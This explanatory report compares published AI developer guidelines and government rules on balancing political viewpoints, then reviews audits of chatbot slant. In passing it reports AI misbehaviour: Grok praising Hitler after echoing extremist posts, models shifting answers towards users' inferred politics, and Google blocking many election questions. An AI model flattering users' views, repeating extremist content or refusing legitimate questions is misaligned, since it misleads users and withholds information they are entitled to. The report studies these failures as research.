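Some answers also need to make clear who is disagreeing. The philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes disputes among experts from disputes between experts and a large part of the public, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. Economists disagree with each other about the minimum wage. On vaccines and autism, the disagreement is mainly between researchers and some of the public, and a politician's appointment to run a health agency doesn't make it a dispute among researchers.

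### Settled in one country, open in another

One teacher in Hess's 2004 article belonged to Amnesty International and taught the death penalty as a question with a clear right answer, pointing out that the United States was at odds with world opinion. Hess calls this approach "denial", because the teacher denied that the issue was controversial. Every country in the European Union has abolished the death penalty, and few politicians there campaign to restore it, but these pupils would grow up to vote and sit on juries in the United States, which still executes people.

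A teacher can assume that the class lives in one country, but an AI assistant may get the same question from users in Paris and Texas. If it followed local politics, it would treat the death penalty as settled for one user and open for the other, though the reasons for and against it are the same in both places.

Local public values can be a much worse guide. A 2023 Ugandan law allows the death penalty for some same-sex acts. An assistant that used each country's laws to decide which questions are settled would have to tell Ugandans that gay sex is wrong and Canadians that it isn't.

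Separating a mixed question into its parts also helps when users live in different countries. The law and public opinion differ between countries, so the assistant should report them for the user's own country. Vaccines have the same effects in Kampala as in Toronto, and an argument is equally sound in both, so the assistant's account of these should not change with the user's location.

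## What rules have AI companies and governments written for assistants?

A developer needs a default for these judgements because its model answers millions of people. Several publish the defaults they aim for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has gone furthest by including a sentence on how much attention each view should get. Governments have mostly regulated narrower matters, such as which AI systems public agencies may buy and what chatbots tell voters.

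### A rule with two measures of support

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, an assistant discussing a topic with several perspectives should fairly describe the significant ones, particularly those that reliable sources support, and give the strongest arguments for each. It should also "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

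OpenAI's Model Spec uses a threshold followed by proportional weight, as Wikipedia does. But Wikipedia's editors disregard how many people hold a view, while OpenAI counts both how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. The Spec has no formula for combining these two factors.

That matters when acceptance and evidential support conflict, as they do over taxes on tips, which 79% of voters but only 10% of economists wanted to end. If economists' views stand in for evidential support, and everyone who didn't favour the change counts as an opponent, supporters have a 79% share of acceptance (*a*) and a 10% share of evidential support (*e*). An assistant could average the two shares, (a + e)/2, or multiply them and rescale, ae/(ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)).

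| How the assistant weighs support | Words for supporters, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Acceptance only | 237 |
| Average of the two | 134 |
| The two multiplied and rescaled | 88 |
| Evidence only | 30 |

The first and last rows meet only half of the sentence's requirements. The two middle rows meet all of them, but one gives supporters 50% more space than the other.

When OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024, one critic complained that it let popularity decide how much attention a view got and even what counted as true. Weighing evidence as well as popularity partly answers the complaint. But if popularity still counts on factual questions, creationism has enough support in the United States to get some space in an answer about human origins.

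### Facts, values and human rights

Other parts of the Spec reduce this problem by distinguishing between kinds of question. On factual questions, such as whether the earth is flat, OpenAI wants the assistant to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide or slavery, it should clearly state that they are wrong.

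The most sensible reading of these rules together is that evidence determines how much space a view gets on factual questions, and acceptance determines it on moral ones. The two measures would then conflict only on mixed questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, and an assistant could separate the factual and moral parts of those. This is an interpretation, though, and the attention rule itself does not distinguish factual questions from moral ones.

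OpenAI's Model Spec has no test for deciding whether a dispute is a moral question, on which the user gets several perspectives, or a human rights violation, on which the user gets one answer. Slavery is an easy case because almost nobody defends it. The death penalty is harder because Amnesty International considers it a human rights violation, while American law allows it. Even euthanasia, OpenAI's example of an open question, violates the right to life according to some opponents.

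OpenAI also rules out false neutrality where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should just answer yes. It may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it shouldn't try to persuade the user. Explaining and persuading are hard to separate, since a good explanation of why a theory fails will persuade some people.

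Finally, the assistant must not steer users towards its own agenda, including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Every short answer emphasises some views and omits others, so the ban makes sense only as a rule about motive. That will make it hard for outsiders to enforce, just as it is hard for the FCC to judge why a producer booked a guest.

OpenAI also counts refusing to engage with controversial topics as steering, and tells models never to avoid a subject just because it is sensitive. Like the fairness doctrine, this rules out silence as a way of treating every view equally.

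### Worked examples that split almost evenly

The Spec includes sample replies that OpenAI marks as acceptable or unacceptable. Three of the acceptable replies set out two positions, so the length of each position can be compared with the attention rule. The counts below exclude opening and closing remarks.

| Question | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Should taxes on the wealthy rise? | 54 words for | 64 words against |
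| Do you believe in affirmative action? | 19 words for | 22 words against |
| Is it better to adopt a dog or buy from a breeder? | 36 words for adopting | 45 words for a breeder |

In all three replies, the shorter side gets 44 to 46% of the words, which is much closer to equal time than to any obvious measure of support. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 58% of Americans wanted higher tax rates on household incomes above $400,000. If words were divided in proportion to that support, supporters of higher taxes would get about 68 of the 118 words instead of 54. None of the three replies describes how opinion or evidence is split.

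Anyone who learned the attention rule from these examples would learn to split answers roughly in half. OpenAI may not have meant the lengths to teach anything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the examples make a key distinction clear and aren't full, realistic conversations, but it also says they show how to apply a principle in practice.

### Who can switch off the balance?

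OpenAI's Model Spec gives every principle a level of authority. Objectivity is at the "user" level, so users and developers can override it. They must do so explicitly, because OpenAI doesn't want hints in a conversation to shift the model's factual stance. For example, a user who asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys should get that argument, and knows it is one-sided.

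The same OpenAI model can be balanced in one app and partisan in another, and users of other companies' products can't always tell which they have. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it replies "No" and argues against it. OpenAI treats this as correct behaviour, while acknowledging that the user may not know about the instruction. In its own product, ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose.

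This freedom is reasonable for a debate-practice tool or a campaign's own chatbot, but harder to defend in an app presented as a neutral news source. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of deliberate deception, but enforcing them after a violation protects users less than an on-screen notice would.

### The revision of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A comparison in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, shows that "Seek the truth together", which had contained the attention rule, is no longer a main heading.

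The updated Model Spec keeps objectivity as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. Press accounts don't mention the attention rule. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them "philosophically and practically similar", so the rule may well still be there, although a summary could easily miss a change to one sentence.

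Two other changes could affect which views people see. One is new guidance on using memories of past conversations to understand what someone wants. Suppose a user has argued for gun control for months and then asks whether it works. The model shouldn't lean towards gun control in its answer, but it could reasonably skip arguments the user already knows and spend more words on unfamiliar ones. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model must also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, which should help keep it from changing answers based on a guess about someone's politics.

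OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, leaving style to adapt to what people prefer. If answer length follows preference too, each user's taste will set the hidden threshold for including a view, and people who like short answers will see fewer views even if they didn't ask for that.

An earlier revision, in August 2026, had clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Such premises matter here because a question like "Why do vaccines cause autism?" assumes a false answer to a settled question.

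Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Respondents could usefully ask OpenAI whose acceptance counts.

### Anthropic asks for fair accounts, without shares

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and thinks the revision widened the gap. The constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to a judge's, a mediator's or a civil servant's. People in these roles serve people with opposing politics, so they keep quiet about their personal opinions on divisive subjects.

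Under the constitution, Claude should by default offer balanced information on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. This is close to the epistemic criterion. Anthropic gives the ethics of abortion as an example of the first kind of question and the roundness of the earth as an example of the second. These examples don't help much with cases in between, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the new examples in OpenAI's Spec, many of which have obvious answers.

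Claude should also be able to make the case for a position in terms that its supporters would recognise and endorse. This requirement guards against weak arguments for one side better than a word count would. But it doesn't determine how long each case should be, or how little support a view can have before Claude leaves it out.

Anthropic had published more specific guidance in November 2025, along with even-handedness scores for several companies' models. It wanted Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. It also trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. If Claude took that literally, it might hedge about human-caused warming, since Americans associate accepting it with one party. The constitution later ruled this out in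 principle by rejecting false balance.

In late 2025, the instructions for Anthropic's own apps began, in effect, to require some balance in persuasive writing. When a user asked for a case for a position, Claude was to write it but end with opposing perspectives or disputed facts. This protects readers who might mistake the piece for a full account, though it will annoy a student who has to argue one side of a debate.

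### Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers have published less. Google's guidelines call for its Gemini app to present several points of view on contested subjects in a balanced way, unless the user asks for a particular one. But in 2024 Google began blocking many election questions and sending users to its search engine. Blocking and redirecting questions this way could count as steering under OpenAI's Spec.

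When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and said it wanted Llama to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Presenting both sides works better for a referendum than for a question about high rents, which has many possible answers.

In mid-2025 xAI published its instructions for its chatbot, Grok. For current events and subjective claims, Grok was to find sources representing all parties and assume that media viewpoints were biased. This set a very broad test for including views but no rule for weighting them. One version added that Grok shouldn't avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler on the social network X, and xAI deleted that line. The company mainly blamed other instructions, which had led Grok to echo users'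 extremist posts, so the episode is weak evidence about the deleted line. It does show that a model told to reflect the views of people around it needs some test of which views deserve repeating.

In September 2026, Microsoft also released a 37-page draft code of conduct, which focuses on keeping humans in control of advanced AI, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

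### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23, 2025. It applies to the language models that federal agencies buy and sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when people want facts or analysis, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas.

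Under the second principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them. A company can therefore comply partly through disclosure, for example by publishing its model's instructions. Disclosure is more practical than asking officials to certify every answer as neutral, and it would expose hidden instructions like the one in OpenAI's affirmative action example.

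The order's only example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Its supporters can point to the words "such as", which extend the rule to dogmas of the right. But naming only one side's beliefs is likely to make suppliers more careful about leaning left than about leaning right. Many Americans consider it an open question whether companies should run diversity programmes, and a neutral rule would protect both answers equally. China's 2023 rules are a far more extreme case of a government favouring its own doctrine, since they require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values".

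In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued a memorandum on how to apply the order. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts for language models and obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as a description of the model and an acceptable use policy. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. That month the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause that included the neutrality requirement.

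None of this entitles the public to balanced answers from ChatGPT. It may still affect the answers people see, because a developer would rather maintain one model than two. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes the federal government as the technology industry's biggest buyer, which pressures companies to prove their models are neutral.

### European regulators focus on elections

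The European Union has no general requirement that assistants be neutral. Its AI Act classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so they are subject to requirements such as documentation and human oversight. A general-purpose assistant that explains party programmes doesn't clearly fall into that group.

The European Commission issued election guidelines in 2024 for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It recommends that services that generate text with AI base election information on reliable sources as far as possible, warn users about errors and direct them to official sources. Official sources can answer questions about where and when to vote, but they are little help with which party has the better housing policy.

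Eight days before the national election of October 29, 2025, the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to prevent it. The authority had tested four chatbots as voting advisers, using profiles of imaginary voters. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first in 56% of cases. Some other parties almost never came first, even for voters whose opinions matched theirs.

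That is compatible with OpenAI's rule against avoiding sensitive subjects, though the two seem to conflict. An assistant can explain what each party proposes on housing and decline to say which party the user should vote for. It could also send the user to a purpose-built voting advice tool. Such tools can disadvantage small parties too, as the Wahl-O-Mat did, but their designers ask every party the same questions and publish the replies.

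### The texts side by side

| Text | Which views get in | Basis of weight | Settled facts | Exceptions | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Significant views, especially in reliable sources | Acceptance and evidence | Emphasise the best-supported position | Rights violations, questions with no valid opposing view | Yes, explicitly |
| Anthropic's constitution | Views on which reasonable, informed people differ | None given | State them plainly | No false balance | Yes, within limits |
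| Google's Gemini guidelines | Several points of view | None given | Rely on authoritative sources | Many election questions from 2024 | Yes |
| US order and memorandum | No test | None given | Be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty | Disclosed or requested judgements | Yes |
| EU election guidelines | No test | None given | Use reliable and official sources | Only very large services | Not covered |

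Of the texts in the table, only OpenAI's gives a basis for weighting views. To calculate each view's share from it, a developer would first have to decide whose acceptance of the view counts, which could be that of people in the user's country, people worldwide or people who have studied the question. The other texts ask for balance or neutrality, which a developer could satisfy with either an equal or a proportional split. None of the texts sets a minimum level of support, a minimum number of words per view or a rule about which view comes first.

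Leaving some of this open is reasonable, because a fixed percentage wouldn't make sense for questions that no pollster has asked, and a fixed order would give one side a lasting advantage. But OpenAI publishes its Spec partly so that people can tell intended behaviour from bugs, and a user who gets a 50–50 answer on a question that divides the public 80–20 can't tell whether OpenAI intended it.

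## Which views do assistants include, and how much room do they give them?

Companies publish what they want their models to do, but finding out what the models actually do requires questioning them. Most of these tests, which researchers call audits, measure whether a model leans left or right rather than how its answers divide their space. An assistant could give conservatives half the words and still lean left by choosing weak conservative arguments, or it could avoid leaning by leaving out arguments from every side. A few audits record which views an answer includes, and these are more useful for judging allocation rules.

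### One side or both

Schaul's June 2026 test for the Washington Post, with its 30-word limit, is the most direct check on which views assistants include. The Post sorted six models' answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left-leaning side in the other 43%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on "conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

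GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty and left out the case for it, which most Americans accept. An assistant following equal time, proportional weight or a threshold based on American public opinion would have included that case. A 20% threshold based on academic philosophers' views could exclude it, since fewer than a fifth of them accept the death penalty, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it surveys philosophers to decide which views to include.

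A test that treats including two sides as the ideal on every question will sometimes reward false balance. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. A 10% threshold might well have excluded it. The Decoder also points out that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

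The Post's percentages show whether a side appeared but not how many of the 30 words it got. Gemini could have given one side 25 words and the other five, and the answer would still have counted as including both.

Schaul's test built on a larger study of readers' impressions, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and showed pairs of them to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements of which way the answers leaned. Readers, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw a leftward slant in almost every model's answer, as Stanford Graduate School of Business reported. Readers rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows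 how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Schaul found the same two companies at the extremes a year later, with newer models and a different method, which makes both results more believable.

Readers' impressions can't show what caused the slant, because someone who calls an answer left-leaning may have noticed a missing argument, a loaded word or an unequal split of space. Westwood and colleagues also found that telling a model to be neutral made readers see less slant but made the answers more ambivalent. An answer can seem neutral because it presents two strong cases or because it has very little content, and only the first would help someone who wants to know what each side thinks.

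### Eight parties and 148,000 texts

Two-sided tests suit the United States better than countries with many parties. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro. The study combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, including essays, speeches and social media posts. Each prompt had three versions: one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. This made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 texts in total.

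Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into six groups: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or balanced, mostly against, only against, and refusals. This comes closer to measuring proportional weight than counting sides does, because it separates texts that mention the opposing case from those that ignore it. But "mostly in favour" could mean 60% of the words or 95%, and the neutral group also includes texts that describe a proposal without giving anyone's arguments.

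The table compares the five companies whose models appeared in both this study and Schaul's. The last two columns count the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts from neutral prompts fell into one group.

| Company | Only left-leaning arguments, Schaul | Mostly balanced texts, Sweden | Mostly one-sided texts in favour, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% of answers | 77 of 107 proposals | 2 |
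| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 | 38 |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 | 21 |
| xAI | 40% | 9 | 50 |
| Google | 7% | 43 | 27 |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the American test and by far the most balanced in the Swedish one. The two tests used different model versions for some companies, but their requests also differed a great deal. Schaul allowed 30 words, while the Swedish study allowed about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. A model that gives only one position in a short answer may cover both when it has more space.

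The prompts may also explain some of the one-sided Swedish texts. One of the study's examples of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that argues only for the euro has done what the user asked. Such prompts would help explain why no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals, and Bruinsma and colleagues warn that wording may account for this result.

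Results also varied with the writing task. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, xAI's Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts only in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and refused three times. Someone who asked for one text could have received an argument for either side or a neutral text. On average, Grok leaned against the proposal, while the other five models leaned in favour.

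There are several fair ways to divide space among the parties' positions. Three parties strongly supported a third legal gender and the other five opposed it. In the parliament elected in 2022, the three supporting parties held 66 of the 349 seats. In a 300-word answer, supporters would get 150 words if the two sides got equal space, about 113 if each party did, and about 57 if space were proportional to seats. The study scored the direction of each text, not how it divided space, so it can't show which of these divisions a model came closest to.

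Bruinsma and colleagues measured how far each model's average position was from each party's on a scale from −2 to +2. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was almost exactly as close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) therefore describes the models as usually near the middle of Swedish politics.

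The Social Democrats' small lead could come partly from how firmly the parties answered. The study scored a balanced text 0 but gave every party −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal. A model that balanced everything would therefore be at least one point from every party on each proposal, and closest overall to the party with the mildest answers.

The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 test of chatbots as voting advisers produced much harsher results because it looked at which party came first. One chatbot put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA first in over 80% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that across all four chatbots, the PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks–PvdA in 25%. The two parties together won about 29% of the vote.

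Recommending a single party is like holding an election for a single seat, because only one party can win. A voter on the moderate left may agree almost equally with three parties, but chatbots kept choosing the best-known one on that wing. The same chatbots might have described all three fairly if asked what each party proposed. The test therefore shows that they made poor voting aids, but not how they divide space when they aren't choosing a winner. The problem matters most for younger voters. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for such advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

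### Equal help for opposite requests

In November 2025 Anthropic audited AI models using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained matching requests from opposing sides. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and the other for an essay opposing them. A grader compared the two replies for depth, strength of evidence and willingness to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides alike in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

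These models are now out of date. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by AI. The site couldn't find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind the new score. If Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs, the number of uneven pairs fell from about 70 to about 14.

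An improvement that small is hard to interpret because people don't agree that closely on what counts as even-handed. Human graders who judged pairs of replies for Anthropic in 2025 agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The Stochastic Parrot ran its own 36 pairs through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from another company found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. That fits Anthropic's result, but 34 out of 36 would also be unsurprising for a model whose true rate was 85%.

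A high score on paired prompts is weak evidence of how a single answer divides its space. Suppose one user asks for the case for a rent freeze, another asks for the case against it, and a model writes 300 words for each. If the two essays are equally good, the pair gets the top score, although each reader saw only one side. The pair would also get the top score if the model gave 60 words of each essay to counterarguments. Paired prompts can detect a model that writes a strong case for one side and a weak or hedged one for the other, but they can't show whether it gives views equal time, weights them proportionally or leaves some out.

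Anthropic's 2025 evaluation shows this gap because it also measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of replies, Grok 4 in 34%, Llama 4 in 31% and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Llama 4 was far less even-handed than Sonnet 4.5 across pairs, yet it acknowledged opposing views slightly more often. The acknowledgment rate is the measure that tests inclusion, but it gets much less publicity than the even-handedness score.

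Paired prompts also need sensible topics. If one prompt asked for the case that vaccines cause autism and the other for the case that they don't, a model would score best by arguing both equally well.

### "Name one candidate"

Some audits rule out a balanced answer by making the model choose. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge or "list both sides without deciding". Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races.

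Local opinion made some difference, but neither model came close to following local voters. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 races (85%) in heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 (65%) in heavily Democratic ones. The sources the models found may have contributed to these picks. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%.

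OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its developer interface, through which software queries a model directly, and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A Princeton study published a week later, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), suggests OpenAI was largely right about ordinary questions. People asked for voting advice in their own ChatGPT accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers gave an outright recommendation. But the interface may not be the main reason for the difference, because those users didn't tell ChatGPT not to hedge.

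Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that NPR tested five chatbots and, after pushing, got lists of candidates to vote for from four of them. A forced choice is therefore realistic for a user who keeps pressing, though few users seem to. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and estimated that 0.01% of American conversations with Claude asked whom or what to vote for. That is about one in fifty of the conversations about elections.

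In Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), most users asking about elections wanted information, but those asking about judges and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. Voters know least about these contests, and a hidden lean in an assistant's answer could do more harm there because they may have no party label or news coverage to compare it with.

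Convovo's result is good evidence that the two models lean in opposite directions, but it doesn't show how they divide space among viewpoints, because the prompt banned the kind of answer in which they could have done so. A Danish study in which several models had to take positions on statements from tests that match voters with candidates has the same limitation (University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026)).

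### What ChatGPT remembers about the user

An assistant that remembers past conversations can divide its answer to the same question differently for different people. The Princeton team tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine between October 31 and November 3, 2026. Each person's account sent every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) and were not told which answers had used memory.

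ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so two answers would differ somewhat even if memory had no effect. The researchers therefore repeated each question and compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between answers under the same setting. Memory widened the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers with memory moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

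That is a small shift, about the same as one answer in ten moving by a single point. A few answers changed far more. One Democrat in Michigan got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The results are preliminary, and people who agree to install a research tool in their browser may not be typical users.

The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasised. This is the best evidence so far that personalisation affects how much space answers give each view, as well as which way they lean. The answers moved towards the users' party, whereas they should have moved away from it if ChatGPT had skipped arguments its users already knew.

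Telling a model the user's politics outright has a much larger effect in artificial tests. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77% of the 500 most partisan questions. The share fell to 14 to 43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to 85 to 93% when the prompt introduced the user as a progressive Democrat.

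Törnberg and Schimmel think the models had already guessed that a researcher was asking and wanted a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models which answer the person hoped to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, even with no information about that person. The explanation is plausible, but a model might also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view. In that case it would be following an instruction rather than flattering the user.

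Adapting to the user matters less if the assistant keeps the same position on settled questions. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), six assistants held 7,500 conversations with simulated users whose politics varied at random. All six went along with the user about pineapple on pizza, which shows they could adapt. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user the same position. Timoneda also compared two releases of Grok and found that its behaviour had changed, so an audit of one version may not apply to the next.

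### Why do the audits disagree?

Grok's results are the most confusing. In Schaul's test, Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. In the company Forum AI's study of more than 3,100 questions, Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left (News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026)). In Convovo's audit, Grok 4.7 picked Republicans almost every time. These results can all be true because the audits recorded different things.

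| Audit | What the researchers recorded | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul | Which of two sides appeared in an answer | Inclusion |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Whether a text was one-sided, mostly one-sided or balanced | Inclusion and, roughly, weight |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Whether opposite requests got similar help | Equal treatment across answers |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | How slant changed with memory on | Lean, with some evidence on emphasis |
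| Westwood and colleagues | Which way readers thought answers leaned | Lean |
| Convovo and the Dutch authority | Which candidate or party came first | Lean |
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Which survey answer a model chose | Lean |

Studies disagree partly because they test different interfaces. Auditors like developer interfaces because sending thousands of identical questions through them is cheap, but a chat app adds its own instructions, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that these layers can greatly change the output, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) concludes that scores from developer interfaces don't reliably carry over to chat apps. OpenAI's complaint about Convovo therefore applies to much of this research, including the Swedish study and some tests in which OpenAI did well.

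The wording of a prompt can matter even more. A 30-word limit encourages a model to pick one position, "don't hedge" requires it to, and a request for an argumentative essay invites a one-sided text. People make all of these requests, but nobody knows how often, so a developer can't average the results to find out what a typical user sees.

The studies also use different graders. Human readers notice things that a checklist misses, but their politics affects what they see. Models are consistent and cheap, but the Swedish study used one of Google's models to classify texts that included Google's own, and its researchers hadn't yet finished checking the labels against human coders. The Princeton team used models from two companies as judges, which is a better design, especially because the judges weren't shown which answers used memory.

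The audits' most important difference for allocation is how they define a side. Schaul counted left and right, Bruinsma and colleagues counted for and against, and Convovo counted Democrats and Republicans. None of these counts would show whether an answer left out a third position. For example, an answer that gave only the official Yes and No cases on Australia's Voice proposal would count as balanced under a for-and-against test, even though it left out Lidia Thorpe's call for a treaty.

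None of the audits tests directly for proportional weight either. That would require asking models about questions that divide the public 80–20 as well as 50–50, and counting the words each side gets. A model that followed proportional weight would give the majority view more space on the 80–20 questions, while one that followed equal time would give each side half on all of them.

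## Can fair coverage of views be measured and trained?

Most audits of deployed assistants count only two sides. Other researchers have tried to define good coverage precisely enough to score models on it and train them to improve.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can reflect disagreement among people. A model with Overton pluralism, named after the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time (the Overton window), puts all the reasonable answers into one reply. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in some population would. If a question divides the public 80–20, the Overton model describes both views to everyone, while the distributional model gives 80% of users the majority view and the rest the minority view. In the third approach, the model adopts whatever perspective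 a user requests.

Distributional pluralism applies proportional weight across many answers, but each user sees only one view. It is therefore useful for simulating a survey but a poor way to inform someone. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that turning a raw language model into an assistant through training already moves it away from this approach, towards longer replies that combine several answers the raw model would have given separately.

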